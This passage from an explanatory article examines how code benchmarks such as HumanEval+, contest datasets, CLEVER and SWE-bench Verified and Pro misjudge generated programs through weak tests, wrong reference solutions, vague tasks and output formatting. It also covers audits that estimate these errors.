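- **Branches:** the tests must run every branch of the reference solution that the full set ran. A branch is one of the ways a program can go at an `if` or a loop.
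- **Mutants:** the tests must expose every mutant that the full set exposed. A mutant is a copy of the reference solution with one small deliberate fault, such as `<` changed to `<=`.
- **Known wrong programs:** the tests must expose every wrong program from other language models that the full set exposed.

Finding the smallest such group is a set cover problem, which can take too long to solve exactly. A greedy method gives a good approximation. It picks the test that meets the most outstanding requirements, crosses those off, and repeats until none are left. For example, take three tests for `second_largest` and four wrong programs:

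| Test | Wrong-index answer | Duplicates answer | Returns the largest | Returns the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[4, 9, 7]` | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| `[9, 9, 4]` | fails | fails | fails | passes |

The second and third tests each expose three programs. If the method picks `[1, 2, 3, 4]` first, only the duplicates answer is left unexposed, and `[9, 9, 4]` exposes it. The method then drops `[4, 9, 7]` because it exposes no other programs.

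To check that the smaller set would work on a new model, the researchers built it separately for each model they tested, leaving out that model's own wrong programs. Their scores show how many of the programs rejected by the full HumanEval+ each selection would also have rejected:

| Tests selected by | Average number of tests | GPT-4's 20 programs | ChatGPT's 16 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 11 | 4 | 3 |
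| Mutants | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Known wrong programs | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| All three | 16 | 17 | 13 |

These counts include HumanEval's own tests, so the combined selection adds only six or seven tests per problem and still catches most of the wrong programs. Branch coverage was the least effective criterion for selecting tests. The reference solution for `second_largest` has no branches, so any test covers it completely but may not catch any wrong programs.

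Other models' mistakes were the best guide to which tests to keep, which suggests that language models often make the same ones. Relying on these mistakes also limits HumanEval+ Mini, because the wrong programs came from models available in 2023. If a newer model makes different mistakes, a test that would have exposed them may have been removed.

### Why there may be more wrong programs

HumanEval+ rejected 20 of the 145 GPT-4 programs that HumanEval accepted, and some of the remaining 125 may also be wrong. One failed test shows that a program is wrong, as long as the input is allowed, the reference solution is correct and the time limit is fair. A passed test covers only one input. Adding tests can therefore raise the number of programs known to be wrong but never lower it, so 20 is a lower bound on the number of wrong programs among the 145.

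A thousand tests can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one in 1,000 of the inputs that a generator produces, and the inputs are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them all miss it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For a fault that affects one in 10,000 inputs, the chance is about 90%. Inputs made by mutation are not independent, since many are variants of the same seeds, so they may cover fewer distinct behaviors than the same number of independent inputs would.

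Some faults appear only after a particular series of steps. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) gives an example in which a program has to maintain two lists, `A` and `B`. It must be able to change a number in either list, find the smallest number in part of a list, and copy one list over the other. One wrong program does the copying like this:

```python
A = B      # wrong: both names now refer to the same list
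A = B[:]   # right: A becomes a separate copy
```

With the wrong version of the line, changing one list also changes the other. The program passed all 16 generated tests that the researchers selected for variety, but failed four of the task's eight original tests. A test exposes the fault only if it copies a list, changes one of the two and then queries the other. The generated tests used short series of operations and never combined these three.

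*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) defines the difficulty of a fault as the share of tests that do not trigger it. With the two original tests for `second_largest`, the fault in the duplicates answer has the maximum difficulty of 1 because neither triggers it. Adding `[9, 9, 4]` lowers the difficulty to two-thirds, although the fault is the same. Researchers can use the measure to compare known faults, but not to count faults that no test has triggered.

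HumanEval+ has also become a tool for judging other tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), a language model changes a program, and the software keeps the changed version if it still passes the original HumanEval tests. If that version then fails the HumanEval+ tests, the change counts as a real fault. If it passes, the change may be harmless or may be a fault that HumanEval+ also misses, and someone has to read the code to find out which.

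The extra tests may matter less for newer models. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) tried five models, including GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 24 HumanEval problems and graded their code with the HumanEval+ tests. Between 3% and 12% of their first attempts were wrong. The faults were ordinary logic mistakes, such as a loop that stopped one step early, and almost any test that ran the faulty code would have exposed them. Results from 24 problems are weak evidence about the other 140 in HumanEval.

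### Better tests for contest problems

Programming contests have larger and more carefully written test sets than HumanEval, but the official tests are often secret, so datasets built from contest problems tend to include substitute tests. *AetherCode* (2025) judges such tests by their true positive rate, the share of correct programs that pass, and their true negative rate, the share of wrong programs that fail.

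More tests do not necessarily improve either rate. Large amounts of random data often miss special cases, and invalid tests can reject correct programs. *CodeContests+* (2025) found many incorrect tests in CodeContests, an earlier dataset. The smallest version of CodeContests+ had a quarter as many tests as CodeContests but classified programs considerably more accurately.

*CodeHacker* (2026) checked several datasets in a similar way, using 2,000 problems. In TACO, another widely used collection, about 82% of the test inputs were valid under the problems' own rules. Without the invalid inputs, the tests still accepted roughly one wrong program in six.

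These rates depend on knowing which programs are correct. *AutoCode* (2025), for example, measures how often its generated tests agree with the official verdicts. If a generated test exposes a wrong program that the official tests accepted, the disagreement counts against the generated test.

In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked the official verdicts on 20,375 C++ programs that AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, had accepted for 106 problems. People wrote these programs, so the results measure the tests, not the abilities of language models. Five coding agents, running on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, each wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. The agents saw the problem statement and one correct solution, but not the official tests or the programs under review.

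A program that failed one of these tests was not automatically counted as wrong. The researchers also required that:

1. A majority of eight independently written, accepted solutions agreed on the expected result. Simple brute-force programs settled disputes.
2. The input passed a separate check, written from the problem statement alone, that it was allowed.
3. The failure occurred again when they reran the program.

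The agent on GPT-5.4 flagged 736 programs that had passed the official tests. Seven of these failures could not be reproduced, and 15 were only rounding differences. In another 125 cases, a larger vote among accepted programs showed that the expected result was wrong, and 123 of these cases came from a single problem. The remaining 589 programs were 2.9% of those accepted and came from 74 of the 106 problems. Most returned wrong results, and 44 crashed.

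Differential testing can go badly wrong when the reference is mistaken, as the 123 cases show. Checking that inputs were allowed mattered even more. Across all five agents, Xie and colleagues discarded 1,094 programs because they had failed only on inputs that broke the problem's rules.

Each agent found between 514 and 597 wrong programs, and together they found 906, or 4.4%. Each agent missed many that others found, so adding agents would probably uncover more wrong programs. Human reviewers checked a sample of 203 findings and overturned none.

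The official tests were still better overall. Of the programs with faulty logic that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 93.6%, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents. Random inputs caught about 11 percentage points fewer than the official tests. The agents are therefore most useful as a supplement to official tests, or where none are available. On 41 recent Codeforces problems without available official tests, 50 inputs written by an agent caught about 95% of the known wrong programs.

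### Proof instead of tests

A mathematical proof can cover every allowed input, including those that nobody has thought of testing. It needs a formal specification, which states in logic what the program must do. For `second_largest`, the specification could require the following whenever the list holds at least two different values:

- The result is in the list.
- At least one number in the list is larger than the result.
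- All the numbers larger than the result are equal to each other.

The duplicates answer cannot satisfy this, because on `[9, 9, 4]` it returns 9, and no number in the list is larger. A program called a verifier checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. In 2023, Liu and colleagues considered this the ideal way to judge generated code but thought it too difficult to apply to arbitrary problems.

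Some languages have verification built in, and separate tools add it to ordinary languages such as C and Java. Three common choices are Dafny, which finds much of the proof automatically; Verus, which works on Rust programs; and Lean, which mathematicians also use. *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?* (2025) translated 132 HumanEval problems into Dafny and tested models in six settings. The share of programs that the verifier accepted ranged from 29% to 86%. On 55 problems in Verus, it ranged from 15% to 45%.

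Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications and asked models to write programs with proofs. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The three languages had different sets of tasks, so the rates are only roughly comparable. On the narrower task of verifying Dafny programs, the best results rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

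Those models started from a finished specification, whereas a user normally starts with a request in English. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, tested the whole process on 161 HumanEval problems in Lean. The model has to:

1. write a specification from the English description,
2. prove that it is equivalent to a hidden specification written by a person,
3. write the program, and
4. prove that the program satisfies the hidden specification.

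People took an average of 25 minutes to write each hidden specification and another 15 to review it. The specifications describe the result without saying how to compute it, so that a model can't copy the specification and submit it as the program. The best systems at the time, including ones based on Claude 3.7 and o4-mini, completed all four steps for one of the 161 problems.

A program can be easy to write and test even when proving it correct is an unsolved problem. In one HumanEval task, the program must return the n-th Fibonacci number that is prime. A short Python loop can find the first few and pass the tests. Proving that the loop ends for every n would require proving that infinitely many Fibonacci numbers are prime, which Thakur and colleagues note nobody has done.

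Errors in the benchmark partly caused the low score. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 attempt every problem and explain each failure. They concluded that 80 of the 161 hidden specifications were wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all 80. In 15 cases, the specification used "and" where it needed "if … then". For `second_largest`, that would turn "if the list holds two different values, the result must be …" into "the list holds two different values, and the result must be …". The second version is always false for an empty list, so no program could satisfy it.

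For 13 other problems, the agents wrote a reasonable specification that reflected a different reading of the English than the hidden one did. Most of these differences concerned inputs at the edge of what the task allowed. Input contracts in HumanEval+ address the same vagueness.

On the 78 problems with sound specifications and no other defects, the agent using GPT-5.4 wrote and proved a correct program for 72, or 92.3%. The agent using Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 70, and the one using Kimi K2.5 for 53. The agents had more time than the models in the original test, so the improvement is not due to better models alone.

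A proof can also succeed against a wrong specification. The audit found that 33 of the GPT-5.4 agent's 105 accepted proofs were for wrong specifications. Some of those programs may still do what the English description asks, but the proofs do not show that they do. Trying to prove a program correct revealed only about half of the flawed specifications, and the agents found most of the others by comparing two specifications of the same task.

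Proof is more reliable at revealing specifications that contradict themselves. *WybeCoder* (2026) let agents prove that a task was impossible instead of solving it. On Verina, another Lean benchmark, nearly every model proved 12 specifications impossible for any program to satisfy.

When a model writes its own specification and there is no hidden one to compare it with, the model can leave out part of the request and then prove that the program meets the rest. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) therefore checks both whether the specification covers the request and whether the verifier accepts the program. Specification quality was still a bottleneck on its 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python.

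*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) applies a similarly strict standard to HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several languages. An answer counts only if the proof succeeds and the specification matches the request. In a single attempt, 5.5% of the answers met both conditions. Developing the program and specification together, and repairing them after a failed proof, raised this to 44.5%.

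## Wrong reference solutions, unfair tests and the same faults in larger benchmarks

About half of CLEVER's hidden specifications were wrong, so even a sound proof could not show that a program did what the user wanted. Similarly, if a test-based benchmark has a wrong reference solution or a vague task, extra tests repeat the mistake on more inputs, and correct programs may start to fail.

### Two kinds of marking error

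A false acceptance is a wrong program that passes the tests, and a false rejection is a correct program that fails them. Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 problems, and 70 of the programs are correct:

| | Pass the tests | Fail the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 70 correct programs | 63 | 7 (false rejections) |
| 30 wrong programs | 6 (false acceptances) | 24 |

The model scores 63 + 6 = 69%, only one point below the true figure, although the tests misjudged 13 programs. Each false acceptance adds a point and each false rejection takes one away, so here they nearly cancel out. Changing the tests can upset this balance:

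| Tests | False rejections | False acceptances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 6 | 69% |
| More tests, all fair | 7 | 1 | 64% |
| More tests, a few unfair | 9 | 1 | 62% |
| More tests, all unfair ones repaired | 0 | 1 | 71% |

Adding more tests, all of them fair, reduces the number of programs the benchmark misjudges from 13 to 8, but moves the score further from 70%. A lower score on a stricter benchmark is therefore not always more accurate.

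### Mistakes in HumanEval's reference solutions

To find the 18 defective reference solutions in HumanEval, which affect 11% of its problems, Liu and colleagues wrote their own solution to every problem and compared the two on the same inputs. The defects were of three types:

| Defect | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 10 |
| Unhandled edge case, such as an empty list or string | 5 |
| Too slow on inputs of reasonable size | 3 |

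Problem 124 is one of the ten with wrong logic. The function has to decide whether a date is valid. The original reference solution has one check for months with 31 days and another for months with 30. In simplified form, the second check that Liu and colleagues show works like this:

```python
has_30_days = month in [4, 6, 9, 11]
if has_30_days and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`. It therefore reads the condition for the 30-day months as "(the month has 30 days and the day is below 1) or the day is above 30". For 12-31-1999, the part in brackets is false because December is not in the list. But 31 is above 30, so the whole condition is true and the function returns `False`. The same line rejects the 31st of every other month too. One pair of brackets repairs it:

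```python
if has_30_days and (day < 1 or day > 30):
    return False
```

With the brackets, the month must also be in the list, so this check no longer rejects 31 December. The condition for the 31-day months needs brackets in the same place.

None of HumanEval's own tests for this problem exposed the mistake. It would have mattered more in HumanEval+, which gets its expected results by running the reference solution. With the old reference, a correct program would have failed on 12-31-1999, and a program with the same missing brackets would have passed.

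Formal verification can also catch such mistakes. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build formally verified software, an agent can submit a machine-checked proof that the reference solution violates its specification. The creators used these proofs to correct the benchmark while building it.

### Broken tasks in MBPP+

The EvalPlus team, which built HumanEval+, also extended MBPP, a benchmark with only three tests for each problem. The extended version, MBPP+, initially had 399 tasks. According to the EvalPlus change log, the maintainers removed 21 broken tasks in April 2024, leaving 378, and expected pass@1 to rise by about four percentage points.

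A model that solved 280 tasks and failed all 21 of the removed ones would have scored 70.2% out of 399 and 74.1% out of 378. The maintainers' estimate is close to this gain, which suggests that models had failed nearly all of the removed tasks. Comparing an old MBPP+ score with a new one can therefore show progress where there was none.

In June 2024, the maintainers improved the reference solutions for three more MBPP+ tasks. The HumanEval+ change log lists fixes made after the first release to the contracts, test inputs or reference solutions of nearly 20 problems. Problem 32 appears in three rounds of fixes.

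### Edge cases that the docstring leaves open

Even with a correct reference solution, a test can be unfair if the task is vague. Liu and colleagues point out that a docstring may not specify which inputs are allowed or how the function should handle errors. A capable model can then interpret the task differently from the person who wrote the tests, and fail.

For such cases, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, suggest treating the tests as fair if they would accept every correct program that competent developers might reasonably write after reading the task but not the tests or the original solution. They use this standard for much larger tasks, but it works for a single function too.

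Suppose the docstring for `second_largest` were only "Return the second-largest number in numbers":

| Input | Test expects | Is the test fair? |
|---|---|---|
| `[-5, -2]` | `-5` | Yes. The docstring does not mention negative numbers, but there is only one reasonable answer. |
| `[9, 9, 4]` | `4` | No. A developer could count the two nines separately and return 9. |
| `[7]` | `None` | No. Raising an error would be just as reasonable. |

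The full docstring defines the result as the second-largest distinct value and states that the input has at least two distinct values. The correct output for `[9, 9, 4]` is therefore `4`, so the error on duplicates was the model's fault. `[7]` is not a valid input, so a benchmark should not test it.

### Can a hidden contract be fair?

The input contracts in HumanEval+ prevent tests like `[7]` by discarding every input that breaks a stated condition. But a contract is part of the benchmark's code, and the model may be given only the docstring.

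A hidden contract does little harm by itself, because it only removes tests, and a program that also handles forbidden inputs still passes. It can do harm when a program rejects inputs that the contract allows. If the contract allows zero but the program accepts only positive numbers and raises an error for zero, it fails because of a condition that the model was not shown. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the docstring gave any reason to exclude zero.

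A contract also cannot define the right answer. The list `[9, 9, 4]` satisfies the condition `len(set(numbers)) >= 2`, so the unfair test would remain if the shorter docstring were used.

Liu and colleagues suggest that contracts could also go into the prompt as clarification. This would answer the objection but change the task. A model given `len(set(numbers)) >= 2` has a strong hint that repeated values matter, so its score would not be comparable with that of a model given only the docstring.

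A contract can also hide real mistakes. Liu and colleagues filter out inputs that don't meet the reference solution's conditions. If a docstring allows an empty list but the reference cannot handle one, a contract written to suit the reference would exclude the empty list, and programs with the same fault would pass.

### How SWE-bench marks a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can repair real software. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or a request for a change. Someone later resolved the issue with a pull request, a set of proposed edits that the project's maintainers reviewed and merged.

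The benchmark works like this:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it was before the fix.
2. It returns a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.
3. The software applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of them failed before the original fix and must now pass. The others passed before and must still pass.

The reference solution is the human patch from the pull request. Most of the tests that must change from failing to passing come from the same pull request, and its author wrote them to check one particular fix. They may therefore miss faults in a different patch, or require details that only the original has.

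OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks from SWE-bench (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which then became a standard measure for new models.

### Patches that pass but are wrong

The reviewers left some weak tests in place. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of 300 tasks. They ran the tests on the reference patch and on patches that had already passed. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

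In one task, the function `PolyFit` fits a curve to pairs of x and y values and must handle missing data. The original test covered only the case where both x and y had a missing value. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. If a value is missing only from x, the function therefore stops with an error when it should skip that pair.

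Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 were wrong. They also found that the software that reads test results from a text log had recorded some other log messages as test names. Correcting this revealed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified. Together, the two checks found 169 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite.

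The effect on scores was modest. The leading agent's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, level with the agent that had been second. But the method worked only on tasks that at least one agent had already passed, and GPT-4o writes weak tests by current standards.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on patches from three agents, and 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench had accepted failed.

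They then had a language model write tests on which the agent's patch and the reference patch behaved differently. It succeeded for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A different result is not necessarily a wrong one, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 (28.6%) |
| Correct | 4 (5.2%) |
| Impossible to decide | 51 (66.2%) |

In the undecided cases, the issue did not specify the behaviour on which the two patches differed. In one case, a plotting library crashed when saving a figure to a file. The agent's patch left out the object that caused the crash, and that object was still missing after the figure was loaded. The reference patch made it available again. The only request in the issue was to stop the crash, so Wang and colleagues could not call either behaviour wrong. They estimate that about 11% of accepted patches were certainly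 wrong, and that counting these as correct would raise the agents' scores by about six points.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) reported a much higher figure in *SWE-ABS*. They had a language model write tests for parts of the code that the original tests had missed. The model also wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then wrote tests to expose them. The stronger tests rejected 20% (2,184 of 11,041) of the previously accepted patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

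To keep the new tests fair, they had a model look for tests that depended on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and rewrite them. Three models also voted on which altered patches were equivalent to the reference, and the software loosened any test that rejected a patch voted equivalent.

Their main example is still debatable. The task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. 25 accepted patches did not, and they fail the new test, which uses a password that is not text, such as a whole number. The fault is real because the other program requires text. But the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention such passwords, and a developer could reasonably assume that a password is already text.

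*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate weak tests from vague tasks. An agent lists the task's requirements and writes tests for those that a particular patch may violate. The reference patch has to pass each test, which guards against wrong expected results. A reviewing agent then discards tests of behaviour that the task did not request, without relying on the reference patch. On SWE-bench Verified, the remaining tests refuted 61 of 805 accepted runs by GPT-5.6.

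The estimates for SWE-bench Verified vary partly because each study decided differently what counts as wrong:

| Study | Accepted patches | Judged wrong | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | From three agents | About 11% | Researchers' reading of a sample |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | 20% | Tests built around the reference patch |
| Yao and colleagues | 805 from GPT-5.6 | 7.6% | Tests of requirements in the task |

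The agents also differ, so the method does not explain the whole spread. Yao and colleagues also ran the *SWE-ABS* method on three other benchmarks, and their audit agreed with only about half of its rejections. They object that tests built around a reference patch can penalise choices the task leaves open.

### Patches that fail but may be right

By 2026, the leading models passed most of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

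They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One issue asked pylint, a tool for checking Python code, to use type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails with an ImportError.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One pull request for sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.
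- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified for this reason and because models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share may be higher, because this audit did not check the other 362.

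In an earlier review for the research group Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an estimate of about 6% of the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two agents had solved raised it to 10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

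Reviewers can also disagree about a single task. Brand and Denain, who were deliberately strict, marked one task as invalid because the issue described a failure with negative hours but the tests also covered negative minutes. Aggarwal and Hu would probably consider that test fair, because they expect a correct fix to handle closely related inputs.

Aggarwal and Hu wanted to find unfair tests with less expert labour. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the text of each task and its tests, and counted the tests as too strict only if both models judged them so. On tasks classified as fair or unfair from earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%.

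In one flagged task, a Django form field crashes if someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return exactly `"0-0-0"`. A patch that returns the date as entered stops the crash but fails the test, even though the field already handles other invalid dates that way. On average, the top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

The flagged tasks may be harder, so that gap alone does not prove that the failed patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen only the unfair requirements in the tests, and reran 2,186 failed patches. The loosened tests still had to fail on the original faulty code and pass with the reference patch. In the rerun, 61% of the patches passed.

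More patches would pass looser tests even if the original tests had been fair. To measure this effect, the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the looser tests had probably accepted incorrect patches. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct patches, but it is far enough above the 29% in the control to show that many of the original tests were unfair.

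### The replacement benchmark

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several programming languages. A few months later, it audited SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by agents and a researcher classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and software engineers classed 34.1% that way. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

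Other audits of SWE-bench Pro found similar problems. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the tasks as too strict, and *SWEPatchTest* (2026) kept only 461 of the 731 tasks after a broader check of test quality. Yao and colleagues refuted 29% of the accepted runs on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3% by the time of OpenAI's audit, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some of the broken tasks have weak tests, which make them easier. On others, a model's code may include the detail that a strict test requires, either by chance or because that detail was in the training data.

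### Both errors on one leaderboard

On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated errors are large in both directions. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered the scores of 30 leading agents by 14.6 points on average. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise the scores of 30 leading agents, possibly not the same ones, by a median of 9 points. Both figures may be too high, for the reasons above. Still, an overall score could be roughly right while the verdicts on many individual patches are wrong, as in the example with 100 programs.

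Rankings are less likely to hold once the errors are corrected, because the errors do not affect every agent equally. The stronger tests changed the rank of all 30 agents, and the looser tests changed the rank of 28. The gaps between models are also often tiny. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reproduced results in which the top four models scored between 75.6% and 76.8%, a difference of six tasks out of 500, which is far fewer than the number with doubtful tests.

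### Would maintainers merge the patches?

All of these audits test whether a patch works. A project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features intact. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

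The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the automatic test scores were about 24 points higher than the maintainers' scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

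Only some of these rejections show that the tests accepted a faulty patch. Some patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Those patches may be functionally correct, which is all that SWE-bench is meant to test.

METR also warns against treating the result as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not apply to current models.

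A smaller part of the study seems to contradict the audits of strict tests. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have merged a failed patch for only one issue. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that false rejection is much more common. With only 27 issues, however, the true share of issues affected could be as high as about 19%. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard than correctness, since they turned down a third of the human patches. A patch that worked but was badly written would therefore not have counted as a false rejection. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests, on the other hand, may pass patches that do not fully work.

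## Whether explanatory text around the code counts as a failure

A correct program can also fail before any test runs. Suppose a model solves the `second_largest` task but puts a sentence of explanation above the function. If the evaluator runs the raw output, Python raises a syntax error and the answer fails. In 2023 this caused a public dispute, after three researchers reported that far less of GPT-4's code was usable in June than in March.

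### Fifty easy problems

In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. Both models are obsolete, but how the researchers measured them is still instructive.

They used the 50 newest problems in LeetCode's "easy" category. The earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, which reduced the risk of contamination, meaning that a model has already seen the problems or their solutions in training. Each prompt contained the problem description and LeetCode's Python template, with an instruction to return the code only. The researchers sent whatever came back straight to LeetCode's judge. In a later version of the paper, they also gave the results after removing any text that was not code:

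| Model | Version | Raw output accepted | Accepted after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | June | 2% | 48% |

GPT-4 had four-fifths fewer successes in June than in March when its raw output was tested, but it solved about a third more problems when only the code was tested. In the researchers' printed example, the two versions wrote almost the same program, but the June version put a code fence around it and added a few comments.

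### The same answer with and without a code fence

A fenced answer to the `second_largest` task looks like this as raw output:

````text
```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```
````

In Python 3, a backtick has no meaning outside a string or a comment. The parser therefore reports a syntax error at the very first character and never reaches the function. Without the first and last lines, the answer is an ordinary program:

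```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

This version parses and passes both tests. In a chat window, the fence is useful because the software hides the backticks and displays the program in a separate box. LeetCode's judge doesn't remove the backticks, so it treats them as part of the program.

The extra comments in the June answers didn't cause failures, since Python ignores everything after a `#`. The paper calls the marks "triple quotes", but real triple quotation marks would have caused a different failure. Python treats the text between them as a string, so the file would parse. The error would come only when the judge called a function the file never defined.

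### What "directly executable" combined

Because "directly executable" in this study means accepted by the judge, the raw rates mix formatting, syntax and correctness. The second set of results makes it possible to separate formatting from the rest. The counts below assume that removing text never spoiled an answer the judge had already accepted:

| Model and version | Accepted as returned | Accepted only after removal | Rejected both times |
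|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 26 | 0 | 24 |
| GPT-4, June | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 11 | 12 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 1 | 23 | 26 |

In June, 30 of GPT-4's 35 correct programs came with text that made the judge reject them. The same problem had already affected 12 of GPT-3.5's 23 correct programs in March. The last column can still include a mixture of syntax errors, crashes, slow programs and wrong results.

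Syntactic validity can also be measured in two ways. Raw validity is the share of outputs that parse unchanged, and extracted validity is the share that parse after the evaluator extracts the code. The study reports neither, but its results set limits on both. Code that the judge accepts must parse, so the extracted validity of GPT-4's June answers was at least 70%. Their raw validity was at least 10%, and probably no more than 40% because surrounding text had apparently stopped 30 of the 50 outputs from parsing. A researcher could therefore truthfully report either that most of the 50 answers were valid Python or that most were not, depending on the measure used.

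### How uncertain the rates are

With 50 problems, each one is worth two percentage points. If the problems are like a random sample of easy LeetCode problems, the standard error of a pass rate p is:

```text
standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / 50)
```

For 52%, this is about 7 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends roughly twice as far in each direction. The simple formula works badly for rates near zero, so the intervals below use Wilson's method, a standard alternative:

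| Model and version | Raw output | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 39–65% | 39–65% |
| GPT-4, June | 4–21% | 56–81% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 13–35% | 33–60% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 0–10% | 35–61% |

The fall in GPT-4's raw rate is much too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 52% to 70% is less certain. If the two versions had answered separate sets of 50 problems, the margin of error on the 18-point gain would be about 19 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

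However, both versions answered the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise. It depends on how many problems changed from failed to solved, or from solved to failed. The June version solved nine more problems overall, but the totals don't show how many it gained and lost. If it gained nine and lost none, the result is strong evidence of improvement, since nine changes would all go the same way by chance only once in 256 times. If it gained 14 and lost five, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 16 times.

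GPT-3.5's rise from 46% to 48% is a single problem, so it is no evidence of improvement.

### What the critics said, and about which version

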